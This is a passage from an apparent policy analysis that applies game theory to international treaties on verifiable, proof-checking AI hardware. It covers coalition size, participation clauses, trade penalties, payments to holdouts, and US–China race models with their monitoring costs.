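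Investment then suffers from a hold-up problem. A state with plenty of certified hardware can meet tight limits cheaply, so the others will press it to accept tighter ones at the next negotiation. The state therefore invests little if that negotiation is soon, but invests more if the limits are fixed for a long time, because good technology makes them easier to meet.

States first decide whether to join, and the members then choose the limits and how long the treaty will last. If every expected member joins, they sign a permanent treaty. If one state refuses, the others expect it to join next time, so they sign for a single period to avoid locking in the smaller group. With new talks approaching, each member invests only as much as it would have without a treaty. The refuser escapes the limits for one period but loses the safety that the others' investment would have brought. A short treaty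 is the members' best choice after a refusal, so they don't have to act against their own interests to punish the refuser.

Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, sets out two conditions on the number of members, *m*. Let *δ* be the value a state puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. Let *x* compare how steeply the cost of technology rises with how steeply the cost of cutting consumption rises. A state prefers joining to refusing if

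*m* ≤ 3 + 2*δ*/(*x* − *δ*),

or at any size if *x* is no greater than *δ*. The remaining members prefer a short treaty if

*m* ≤ 1 + 1/(1 − √((*x* + *δ*)/(*x* + 1))).

The second condition exists because one missing member matters less in a large group. Beyond a certain size, the others would sign a permanent treaty without that member. If *δ* is 0.9, the limits are as follows.

| Relative technology cost, *x* | Limit for joining to pay | Limit for a short treaty to pay | Largest coalition |
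|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 30 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| 1 | 21 | 40 | 21 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 50 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 60 | 4 |

When *x* is 1, the first condition gives 3 + 1.8/0.1 = 21 and the second about 40, so up to 21 states can join, seven times the usual limit of three. But the limit falls to six if *x* rises to 1.5. Nobody has estimated *x* for proof-checking hardware, so we don't know which row applies. These figures are upper limits, and a coalition of two or three remains possible in every row.

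The table assumes that governments can bind themselves permanently. If they can commit for only five periods, the limit of 21 falls to nine under Harstad's formula.

In this model, a more thorough treaty can attract fewer members. If the treaty also specifies investment, or fixes its duration in advance, no more than three states join, because a refusal no longer leads to low investment. A hardware treaty that set each member's spending on certified chips would therefore remove this penalty for staying out. The common, openly published chip design that Aarne and Petrie propose might also weaken the penalty, because each state would have less to develop for itself.

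Later research suggests that the hold-up problem is essential to this mechanism. Harstad reports that Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) changed the timing so that short agreements no longer discouraged investment, and the coalition was small again. AI chips take years to develop and replace, so in that respect the mechanism could apply to them. But companies make most of the investment. If their customers want verifiable chips anyway, they may keep investing whether the treaty lasts one year or twenty, and a country would then lose little by refusing to join.

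### What should the treaty count?

Real states are unequal, so a hardware treaty would have to specify what counts as enough participation. It could require a minimum number of members, a minimum share of the world's AI computing or chip production, or the membership of particular named states. Each choice gives different states a veto.

Another invented world has ten states. A has 40% of the computing, B has 25%, C has 14%, and seven small states have 3% each. C makes 60% of the advanced chips, A makes 30% and B makes 10%.

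| Treaty starts when it has | Small states | C, the main chip-maker | A, the largest user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any eight states | Count as much as A | Can stay out | Can stay out |
| 80% of computing | Only one has to join if A, B and C do | Can stay out | Has a veto |
| 80% of chip production | Don't count | Has a veto | Has a veto |
| A, B and C by name | Don't count | Has a veto | Has a veto |

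A head count is simple and gives small states influence, but it doesn't measure how much computing the treaty covers. The treaty could start without A and B, while covering only 35% of the computing. In the real world, states with no AI data centres could ratify with almost no burden to themselves and trigger obligations for the few states that have them.

A threshold based on computing solves that problem but may leave out C, the main producer. If A, B and five small states joined, they would have exactly 80% of the computing, and C could go on making ordinary chips for anyone who wanted them. A threshold based on production would require C's membership, but B, with a quarter of the world's computing, could then stay out.

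Both kinds of share are also hard to measure, and a state might report whatever figure suited it. Shares from a fixed base year would soon be out of date, but using current shares would let a state gain a veto by building data centres.

Naming the states that must join avoids the measurement problem, but each named state then knows that the others can't start without it. This puts it in a strong position to demand payment or weaker rules. A state that becomes important later wouldn't be named, so the treaty could start without it.

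These designs also differ in how believable they are. Suppose that each percentage point of the world's computing under the mandate is worth 0.1 to every state, and keep the cost at 4.5 each. Full participation still gives each state 5.5. If A refuses, the others get only 1.5 each by going ahead without it, so they will wait a year for A if they value a payoff next year at more than 27% of the same payoff this year. If a small state refuses, the others get 5.2 each by going ahead, so they will wait only if they value next year's payoff at more than 95% of this year's. A clause that makes the treaty wait for A is therefore much more believable than one that makes it wait for all ten states. It does not stop the small states from free-riding, but that may be acceptable if they have little computing.

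A combined rule, such as eight states with 80% of the computing between them, would give A and B a veto and still require most of the small states. C could stay out unless the treaty named it or added a production threshold.

States might also join in return for influence over later decisions. *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power* finds that when a committee's members cooperate voluntarily, the voting rules have to give extra weight to those with the least incentive to cooperate, and may have to give some of them a veto. In a hardware treaty, the obvious offer to C would be one of the keys that sign firmware updates. But if every update needed C's signature, C could shut down the other members' data centres by withholding it, so routine renewals would need a separate rule.

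## Theory: the holdout's gains against trade penalties and member benefits

A state that cannot free-ride might still refuse to join, because other states' restrictions can benefit its industry. Members can respond with trade penalties, which make staying out less profitable, or with club benefits and payments, which make joining more attractive. How large these need to be depends on how much the holdout earns by staying out.

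### What a holdout earns

Uncertified firms have lower costs because they don't pay for guarantee processors, inspections or the work of finding proofs. They can also run programs that nobody knows how to prove safe. The saving per chip is about the same however many states join, but the profit from it grows as more do. When half the world is outside the agreement, uncertified firms compete mainly with one another and pass most of the saving on to customers. When only one state is outside, its firms compete with rivals that all bear the extra cost, so they can charge almost as much and keep the difference.

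These firms also win orders from customers in member states who want a cheaper service, or one that the rules forbid. Each state that joins adds to those customers and removes a competing supplier. Companies may then move their data centres to the holdout, and researchers may follow. Governments worry about such moves, which are a form of leakage. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, says the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, partly because it was concerned about leakage.

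A government may value a strategic lead more than any of this income. The holdout can keep building systems that its rivals have agreed not to build, and its lead is largest when every rival has joined the agreement.

Other states may also offer the holdout money or other concessions to join, and, as with a participation clause, the last state needed can ask for the most. Barrett recounts that after the United States announced it would not ratify Kyoto, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for their carbon "sinks", such as forests, as a condition of ratifying.

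Selling uncertified chips is an exception to this pattern. A hardware mandate covers the use of chips as well as their manufacture, so each new member closes its market to uncertified chips, and the last holdout could sell them only at home. But the holdout could still pursue its best business, renting out computing power over the internet, unless members also required proof checks for AI services bought from abroad.

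### The tipping point

In the ten-state example, joining a coalition of five or more costs a state 3.5 overall. Now suppose that each member imposes a penalty that costs every outsider *t*, and that each member's restrictions bring every outsider new business worth *g*. (What members lose by this is already part of the 4.5 that a mandate costs.) An outsider facing *k* members gets *k* + *k*(*g* − *t*). If it joins, it gets *k* + 1 − 4.5. It therefore joins if

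*k*(*t* − *g*) ≥ 3.5.

The table shows an outsider's choice when the penalty is 0.5, first without diverted business and then with *g* at 0.2.

| Members already in | Joins | Stays out, no diverted business | Stays out, with diverted business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 6.3 |

Without diverted business, the tipping point is seven members. At that point an outsider is indifferent between joining and staying out, and by the usual convention it joins. The other two then follow. Full membership is stable, because a state that left would get 4.5 instead of 5.5. But a coalition of five is also stable, because a sixth state would lose 1 by joining, and the treaty would collapse if one of the five left.

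Every state prefers ten members to five, but no single state can bring that about. If two outsiders joined together, they would get 2.5 each, the same as before, and the other three would then want to join too. If no outsiders join, the penalties only reduce the total payoff with five members, from 27.5 to 15, assuming they bring members no income.

With diverted business, a penalty of 0.5 is too small to make joining worthwhile, however many states are already members. The last holdout gets 6.3 outside, compared with 5.5 if it joined. Full membership requires 9(*t* − 0.2) to be at least 3.5, so the penalty *t* must be at least about 0.59. Even then the tipping point is nine, so the penalty makes joining worthwhile only for the last state. Bringing the tipping point back to seven would take a penalty of 0.7.

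The last state is even harder to win over if outsiders share the diverted business. Suppose each member sends away business worth 0.2, split equally among the outsiders. With five members, each outsider gets 0.2, but with nine, the only outsider gets 1.8. If the penalty is 0.58, an outsider will join a treaty with seven or eight members but not one with nine. The treaty stops at nine members because the last holdout, which has collected all the uncertified industry, gets 5.58 by staying out and 5.5 by joining.

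Barrett distinguishes penalties meant to deter outsiders from border charges meant only to neutralise leakage. For AI, such a charge on a foreign service might equal whatever its supplier had saved by skipping proof checks. That would cancel the diverted business, but in the formula it only makes *t* equal to *g*, and the state still saves 3.5 by staying out. Such charges are also hard to calculate for ordinary goods, because customs officers can't see how a factory made them. AI services might be easier, since a guarantee processor can sign a statement about what its chip did, and members could charge any service that came without one.

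### Getting past the tipping point

The original model of this problem comes from Barrett's 1997 paper *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*. As Eichner and Pethig (2014) describe it in *Forging a global environmental agreement through trade sanctions on free riders?*, identical countries each choose whether to abate or pollute, while firms with some market power sell the same product in all of them. Barrett found that a credible threat to stop trading with outsiders can sustain full cooperation, but only when combined with a minimum-participation clause. The clause helps states form a large coalition, which the threat then keeps stable. Once every country has joined, there are no outsiders to punish, so members never actually restrict trade.

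In the 2000 article on the international commons, Barrett makes the general point that a trade sanction that works well never has to be used. So a treaty may depend on its penalties even if its members have never applied them.

Without penalties, a clause requiring all ten states depended on nine of them being willing to abandon a treaty worth 4.5 to each if the tenth stayed out. With a penalty of 0.5, the clause need only require seven states, and the penalty induces the other three to join. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) show in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that a state can safely sign such a treaty, because it takes effect only once enough others have joined to make membership worthwhile.

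Six states might still go ahead without a seventh, despite threatening not to, since they would get 1.5 each. But even then the seventh would get 3 by staying out, less than the 5.5 it would get if it signed and the others followed.

### If outsiders retaliate

So far the outsiders have accepted their punishment. If they answer with tariffs of their own, joining the treaty means entering a trade war with every state still outside. Barrett and Dannenberg calculate the tipping point for this case. If a trade war costs each side *t*, and a state loses *f* by joining before counting any effects on trade, then with *N* states the tipping point is

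(*N* − 1)/2 + *f*/(2*t*).

In the ten-state example, with *t* at 0.5 and no diverted business, the formula gives 4.5 + 3.5 = 8, one more than without retaliation. The result is always more than half of the other states, so a government that thinks each of the others has an even chance of joining will find it safer to stay out.

Penalties hurt small coalitions most. In a coalition of five, each member would exchange penalties with five outsiders and lose 2.5, which turns its gain of 0.5 into a loss of 2. A treaty that obliged its members to impose penalties would need seven members to be worth having. Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, find the same pattern in a more general model. When outsiders retaliate, penalties make a coalition less stable if it has fewer than (*N* + 1)/2 members and more stable if it has more. A hardware treaty should therefore probably delay penalties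 until well over half the relevant states have joined.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" that would impose tariffs on outsiders, and he assumed that all countries would first agree not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg don't consider that promise credible, because the best response for a state facing tariffs is to impose its own.

### Would members carry out the threat?

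A penalty deters only if outsiders expect members to impose it, and whether members impose it depends largely on how much doing so would hurt them. A small tariff can benefit the state that imposes it. Hagen and Schneider explain that when a large importer taxes a foreign product, it buys less of that product, which lowers the price foreign sellers receive. This gain rises in proportion to the tariff, but the loss from trade that no longer takes place rises with the square of the tariff.

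Suppose a tariff of *r* per cent gives a member a net gain of 0.1*r* − 0.005*r*². The member gains most, 0.5, at 10%, breaks even at 20%, and loses 1.5 at 30%. Outsiders should therefore believe a threat of 10% but doubt a threat of 30%. The range of tariffs that benefit the member is narrower for small economies, which buy too little to affect world prices much. Barrett observes that penalties typically become less credible as they become more severe. However, severe penalties are needed to deter a holdout with a lot to gain.

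An export ban has no such built-in reward. The seller loses the sale, and the target loses little if somebody else can supply the product. How far this applies to AI chips depends on who can make them. A seller that can't meet demand anyway loses nothing by refusing one customer, because another is waiting.

Leakage makes free-riding worse, but it can also make a trade ban credible by giving members a reason to enforce it. Suppose data centres moving to the holdout would reduce each member's safety by 1, and refusing to sell chips to the holdout would prevent this at a cost of 0.6 per member in lost sales. Each member then gains 0.4 by enforcing the ban. Barrett argues that fear of leakage was the main reason the Montreal Protocol's trade ban was credible.

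This argument applies better to ordinary chips than to certified ones. Members would have good reason to keep selling certified chips to the holdout, because those chips might make some of its computing safer and a ban might only send it to an uncertified supplier.

The cost of a ban may also fall almost entirely on one member. Suppose a ban gives each of nine members 0.5 in safety but costs one of them, the main chip-maker, 3 in sales. The ban is worthwhile for the group, which gains 1.5 overall, but the chip-maker is 2.5 worse off and will probably refuse to enforce it. The other eight members gain 4 between them, so they could compensate the chip-maker for its loss.

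### Embargoes on the last outsider

Eichner and Pethig tested the strongest trade penalty, a ban on all trade, in a model of ten countries that produce and trade fuel and consumer goods. Nine have signed a climate treaty, and the tenth must decide whether to join. The countries form two groups of five, which differ either in how much climate change harms them or in how much fuel they want. For each case, Eichner and Pethig calculated whether the tenth country would join with and without an embargo, and whether the nine would impose one.

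When the groups differed only in climate damage, the embargo never led the tenth country to join. In some cases where the damage was low and the countries were similar, it broke up a full agreement that would have been stable under free trade. Identical members have no reason to trade with one another, so an embargo on the outsider ends all trade. In this model, full cooperation is unstable without trade.

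The results were better when the groups wanted different amounts of fuel, because members could still trade among themselves during the embargo. With medium extraction costs, one group's demand was fixed at 100 on the model's scale. If the other group's demand was higher by less than about 19, the embargo was useless. If the difference was between about 19 and 48, the embargo would have brought the last country in, and if it was above 48, that country would have joined without the embargo.

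But in every case where the embargo would have worked, one group of members did better by letting the outsider keep trading, so the threat was not credible. Payments between members, like the compensation for the chip-maker above, solved this in only a small share of cases, all with extraction costs in the middle of the range.

These are numerical results from one model. A ban on chips or AI services would be much narrower than a ban on all trade, so it would hurt both the members and the holdout less. The finding about differences among members seems likely to hold for a narrower ban too. If some members design chips, others make them and others run data centres, they can supply one another during an embargo, so they would bear it more easily than a coalition of states that all did the same thing.

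Governments sometimes carry out threats even when doing so harms them, and a model with a single decision may understate this. *Sanctions*, a game-theoretic paper, finds that measures that harm both sides can still extract concessions. The threat alone can be enough, provided the punishment depends on what the target does next.

Outsiders might also reject the penalties as illegitimate. Barrett thinks sanctions are acceptable only against free riders, not against countries that have no interest in the treaty's goal. A country with other priorities and little AI industry could fairly ask why it should pay for a mandate. Barrett adds that penalties must also apply to members that break the rules, or a state could escape them by joining and then ignoring the rules. Governments that might face these penalties themselves may then push for weaker rules.

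### Benefits for members only

A club benefit avoids some of these objections because it takes nothing from outsiders. It gives a state the same incentive to join as a penalty does. If each member gives every other member a benefit of 0.5 that outsiders can't get, and no business is diverted, the tipping point is again seven. But full membership is worth 10 to each state instead of 5.5. If the treaty stalls at five members, each member gets 2.5 and each outsider still gets 5, whereas penalties would have cut each outsider's payoff to 2.5.

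This holds only if the benefit is new. Cutting outsiders off from trade they already have is a penalty, even if it is called a member benefit. Members could lower tariffs among themselves, but Barrett and Dannenberg point out that most tariffs are already low, so raising them against outsiders gives more leverage.

A good club benefit is also one that outsiders can't copy and members don't want to give away. Much of what a hardware treaty would produce doesn't meet these conditions. Outsiders could use the openly published chip design that Aarne and Petrie propose, for example. Tools for writing proofs are easy to copy, and members would be glad to see outsiders use them, because any program proved safe makes everyone a little safer. Members could more realistically withhold access to large markets, scarce chips or joint research.

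### Paying states to join

Members can pay outsiders to join without starting a trade war, and in the example the gains are large enough to fund the payments. Suppose the five members offer each of the five outsiders the 3.5 it would lose by joining. The payments total 17.5, or 3.5 per member. Once all ten states have joined, the five that pay get 2 each, four times as much as before, and the five that are paid get 9 each.

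The payers now have a reason to leave, because the treaty no longer depends on each of them. If one payer leaves the larger coalition, the other four can still fund the payments and come out slightly ahead, with about 0.1 each. They will probably continue, and the one that left will get 9 instead of 2. If a second payer also leaves, the remaining three would lose money by continuing.

For this kind of reason, Barrett concludes that compensating payments alone barely change what a treaty can sustain when it must rely on credible enforcement. A binding promise by the payers to stay in the treaty would solve the problem, but no outside authority could enforce that promise.

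Payments also reward delay, since a state that joins early and pays gets 2, while one that waits for an offer gets 9. If governments expect offers, even those that would have joined without payment have a reason to hold out. Members could limit this by announcing from the start who qualifies. They could, for example, pay only poor countries and only for the cost of compliance, but a rich holdout would then get no payment and might stay out.

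Payments and penalties work better together. The smallest payment the last holdout would accept is 3.5 − 9(*t* − *g*). With *g* at 0.2 and no penalty, that is 5.3, or about 0.59 from each of the nine members. A penalty of 0.4, too weak on its own to bring the holdout in, lowers the payment to 1.7, or about 0.19 each. Barrett notes that compensation makes the threat of sanctions fairer, as it did for developing countries under the Montreal Protocol.

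The other states would have to pay a holdout for giup its strategic lead on top of that price. The tenth mandate is worth 9 to them together, so even with the penalty of 0.4 they would not pay a holdout that valued its lead at more than 7.3. They might pay more if they feared what it would do with the lead, but then the holdout would have a reason to appear dangerous.

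## Theory: games between the leading AI powers

A strategic lead is worth most to the states that could win one. Several recent models therefore include only the two leading AI powers, usually the United States and China, and address whether they would accept an agreement to restrain the most dangerous AI and then comply with it. None of these models includes a proof checker, but their results depend on three things that proof-checking hardware could affect: how quickly each power would notice a breach, what it would cost to monitor the other, and how much a violator could gain before anyone responded.

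### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace people in most economically and militarily important tasks. Each country can work cautiously or rush. The first to succeed gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same approach, each has a 50% chance of being first, but if only one rushes, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either rushes, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

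A country that rushes against a cautious rival gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c*, and a coordination game in which mutual caution is stable if *c* is larger. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%. The gain from rushing is then 0.25 × 8 = 2, so mutual caution is stable if *c* is more than 2. Mutual rushing is stable however large *c* is, because a country whose rival rushes loses *c* whether or not it rushes too.

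*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. A state that builds it while its rival pauses either wins, gaining *W*, or causes a catastrophe, losing *D*. Pausing is better if the probability of catastrophe is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). If *D* is nine times *W*, that means any probability above 10%. One reader replied that the gain from winning might be as large as the loss from catastrophe, in which case the probability would have to exceed 50%.

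Verification can help more in a coordination game, where each state will cooperate if it is confident that its rival will. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the AI race is a coordination game, and that because the race is so dangerous, verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation".

Fast detection can also sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and one strategy they consider is to rush permanently once the other has rushed. With the same numbers, *c* at 1, and equal income from both approaches until AGI arrives, a country that breaks the agreement incurs the full loss of 1 but gains 2 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. Cooperation therefore holds if the chance of that is below 50%. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each month, the chance is 46% for a breach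 that goes unnoticed for a year and 60% for one that goes unnoticed for 18 months, so detection within a year would be just fast enough.

### What would tempt a power to break the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie model two powers that already have an agreement, and set the value of keeping it at 1. If one state secretly breaks it, the other eventually notices and both race. Winning is worth *U*(*W*), while losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that ruins both. *P*(doom) is the chance of catastrophe in the race, and *P*(*W*|*D*) is the chance that the first state to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. The agreement is stable if

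*U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × *P*(*W*|*D*) < 1.

The left side is what a state can expect from breaking the agreement. In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, so the left side is 1.35 × *P*(*W*|*D*). This is below 1 if the first defector has less than a 74% chance of winning. Equal rivals that start racing together have a 50% chance each, so breaking the agreement would be worthwhile only if it gave the defector a large head start.

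The result is sensitive to both inputs. The table gives the chance of winning above which a state would break the agreement.

| Value of winning | 5% chance of catastrophe | 10% chance | One-third chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 100% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| 4 | 26% | 28% | 38% |

If winning is worth 4, all the figures are below 50%, so a state would break the agreement even without a head start. If it is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is above one-third, even a state certain to win the race would keep the agreement. In general, such a state would keep it when *U*(*W*)(1 − *P*(doom)) is below 1, or equivalently when *P*(doom) is above 1 − 1/*U*(*W*). Aarne and Petrie's text gives this threshold as 1/*U*(*W*), which is correct only when *U*(*W*) is 2. If winning is worth 4, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed 75%, rather than the 25% that their formula gives.

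Their inputs are judgements. They support the 10% with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The value of 1.5 is a compromise. A state that wanted all the territory and resources it could get might value winning at 2 to 10, while one content with its present position would value it at little more than 1.

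Treating defeat as being as bad as catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable than it would be. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to other humans than have AI destroy them. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% limit would fall to about 68%.

A state that is ahead gives up more by joining. If it has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, slightly more than the agreement, which is worth 1. Aarne and Petrie say that such a state might still join under plausible assumptions, but with the numbers from their example, it would join only if the chance of catastrophe were raised above one in six.

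The weaker state can expect only 0.27 from racing, so it could make large concessions and still do better than by racing. Aarne and Petrie suggest concessions as the remedy, and one worth a little over 0.08 to the leader would be enough.

### Hardware that reports and hardware that blocks

Hardware could support such an agreement by reporting what each state's chips have done and leaving the response to governments, or by blocking forbidden programs. Proof-checking hardware is designed to block them, though it could also report.

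Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable than one based on blocking. If the chips only report, a state can start racing as soon as it learns of a breach, which keeps the first defector's chance of winning close to 50%. If the chips block, a state has to find a way around the block before it can cheat, but once it has, its own chips are free while its rival's are still locked. It might also be able to veto the update that would unlock the rival's chips.

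Suppose breaking a reporting agreement gives a state a 55% chance of winning, and finding a flaw in blocking hardware gives it an 85% chance. With Aarne and Petrie's values, the first breach is worth 0.74 and the second 1.15, so only the second is better than keeping the agreement. A state that can look for flaws unnoticed also risks little by looking. The 13 bugs that Cai and colleagues found in an existing proof checker suggest that it might well find one.

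Reporting has its own weakness, because every state keeps a large stock of unrestricted computing power. If the agreement collapsed, all the states could turn this power to forbidden uses at once, and the race would probably be more dangerous than if there had been no agreement. In the formula, this extra danger makes a breach less tempting, but states would still face it if a breach happened anyway.

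Blocking is also better if a breach lasting only hours could do catastrophic damage or give the violator a decisive advantage, because a report would come too late. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find this scenario particularly plausible. They suggest combining blocking and reporting, with chips that block the most dangerous kinds of training and report safety test results for other powerful models.

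### What monitoring costs

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a cost of monitoring. In its model, a leading state and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A state that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6. Without monitoring, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

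Let *m* be the rate at which monitoring would uncover a secret advance, in findings per month, and let *w* be the number of months in which the other state can still respond effectively. The chance that a breach goes unnoticed for that long is e^(−*mw*). If the other state notices in time, it resumes its own program and both get 1.0. Monitoring deters a breach if

3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5.

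This requires the chance of escaping timely detection to be at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%. A 32% chance of timely detection is therefore enough, which requires a monitoring rate of at least 0.383/*w*.

Each state must also prefer monitored cooperation to racing. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing before monitoring, which lowers each state's payoff by 27*m*, so neither will accept a monitoring rate *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings per month. States can meet both conditions only if the response window is at least 6.9 months.

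Both states keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later has more computing power and needs less time to catch up with the paused leader.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Most a state will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

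In Gan's model, the states can sustain cooperation until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, they could do so until month 31.8, when too little of the pause would be left for a secret program to catch up before the planned restart. If it cost twice as much, they would never reach an agreement, because they would need a window of 13.8 months and they start with 12. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) had already described deterrence as a temporary and potentially unstable way for states to protect themselves. In the model, the growth of computing power determines when deterrence stops working.

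The date is only an illustration. Gan says the values placed on survival and strategic control were not based on evidence. A breach also benefits the cheater only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader resumes on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first.

A government might also want monitoring to make any breach likely to fail. With just enough monitoring to deter a breach, a breach that happened anyway would still have a 68% chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring. This would reduce each state's payoff by 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

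### Could the hardware buy more time?

Proof-checking hardware would help most directly by making monitoring cheaper, if signed reports from chips could replace some inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that checking from outside is difficult because a state could split a large training run among several small data centres, or make training hard to distinguish from the ordinary use of a finished model. A chip that recorded what it ran would make both harder to do, but only if the state used such chips.

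Hardware that locks chips could also slow the response. In Gan's example, a one-month delay in restarting moves the last date for cooperation from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. But if the same hardware halved the cost of monitoring, cooperation would last until month 25.4 even with the two-month delay. Locking the chips could therefore be worthwhile if it made monitoring much cheaper.

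Proof-checking hardware might have its largest effect on the computing power available to a state that cheats. Gan assumes that a secret program benefits from all the growth in a state's computing power. If new chips refused to run unproven programs, the secret program would have to rely on older chips, and the response window might stop shrinking. This could matter a great deal, because the date when cooperation ends is very sensitive to growth. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, cooperation ends at month 10.9. However, a single flaw in the proof checker could suddenly make the newer chips available to the secret program.

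The agreement could also require both states to do the same amount of safety research. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. With that reduction, cooperation in the example becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. Hardware that recorded how much computing power went into safety research could help verify that states were meeting this requirement, but not the quality of the research.

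### Rivals that are nearly equal

The follower in Gan's main example is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. About 81% of its initial progress comes from the spread of the leader's ideas, and it has less left to learn as it gets closer. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could do the research itself and close the gap in 4.4 months. Deterring this second follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the states would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

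If the two states are exactly level, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating state ahead. Cooperation then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. It can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead requires 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, but it can't start if six months' worth is enough.

### Too dangerous to retaliate

In Aarne and Petrie's model, more danger always makes an agreement more stable. In Gan's model, more danger can make it less stable, because a state that discovers a breach can choose to stay paused. In the main example, that state resumes its program, since racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. But Gan's underlying scenario is much more dangerous than the example, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both states race from the start. At that level of risk, the leader would rather wait than race. The follower can predict this, so no amount of monitoring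 deters it from breaching the agreement.

Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous, and the leader's threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation is possible only from that point until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the states would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

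This is a good argument for hardware that blocks forbidden programs. Blocking doesn't depend on the other state's willingness to retaliate, so it may be most valuable when a race would be most dangerous.

### Four strategic worlds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when states would pause work on superintelligence if nobody monitored them. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which each of the two states suffers a loss of *C*. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is now the winner's advantage. Pausing here means putting safety ahead of speed, so a state that pauses can still win.

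Suppose two equal states are in a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1), with fairly little uncertainty about the technology. If one pauses, the other can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing. Racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), compared with 0.5 for pausing, so pausing is better if *C* is above about 1.6. If the rival is already racing, pausing is better only if *C* is above about 8.9, by a similar calculation.

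These thresholds divide the possibilities into what Roussel and colleagues call strategic worlds:

- **Preemption:** *C* is below 1.6, and both states race.
- **Trust:** *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9. Each state wants to do what the other does, so they may both pause or both race.
- **Safe Harmony:** *C* is above 8.9, and both states pause.
- **Subversion:** the front-runner pauses while the laggard races. This requires unequal states. If the front-runner has a 90% chance of winning when both choose the same policy, it happens when *C* is between about 1.0 and 3.7.

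A smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier to sustain. Reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers the first threshold for equal states from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling the technological uncertainty has a similar effect, because racing then does less to improve a state's chances.

Proof-checking hardware could help by exposing a secret racer before it got far. If a quick response cut the racer's chance of winning from 82% to 68%, the first threshold would again fall to about 0.8. But the second threshold would stay at 8.9, because better detection doesn't help against a rival that is already racing openly. The hardware could therefore move states from Preemption to Trust, where they would still have to persuade each other to pause.

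Aarne and Petrie disagree with Roussel and colleagues about which state is harder to persuade. In Aarne and Petrie's model, it is the leader, because the agreement takes away its good chance of winning. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, it is the laggard, because a mutual pause leaves the leader just as likely to win as before. A hardware treaty would therefore give the laggard a reason to refuse if it froze the leader's advantage, and the leader a reason to refuse if it removed that advantage.

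Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that followed. These are signs of concern, but they don't show how governments would weigh a catastrophe against winning, which is what *C* measures.

### Beyond two governments

A third state could undermine an agreement between the two leaders even if both kept it. Suppose that an outsider has a 20% chance of wiping out the agreement's value to the leaders, and that either leader could prevent this by racing. Keeping the agreement is then worth 0.8 instead of 1, and the 74% limit in Aarne and Petrie's example falls to 59%. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would leave less room for a pause. The leaders would then also face the free-riding that keeps coalitions of many states small.

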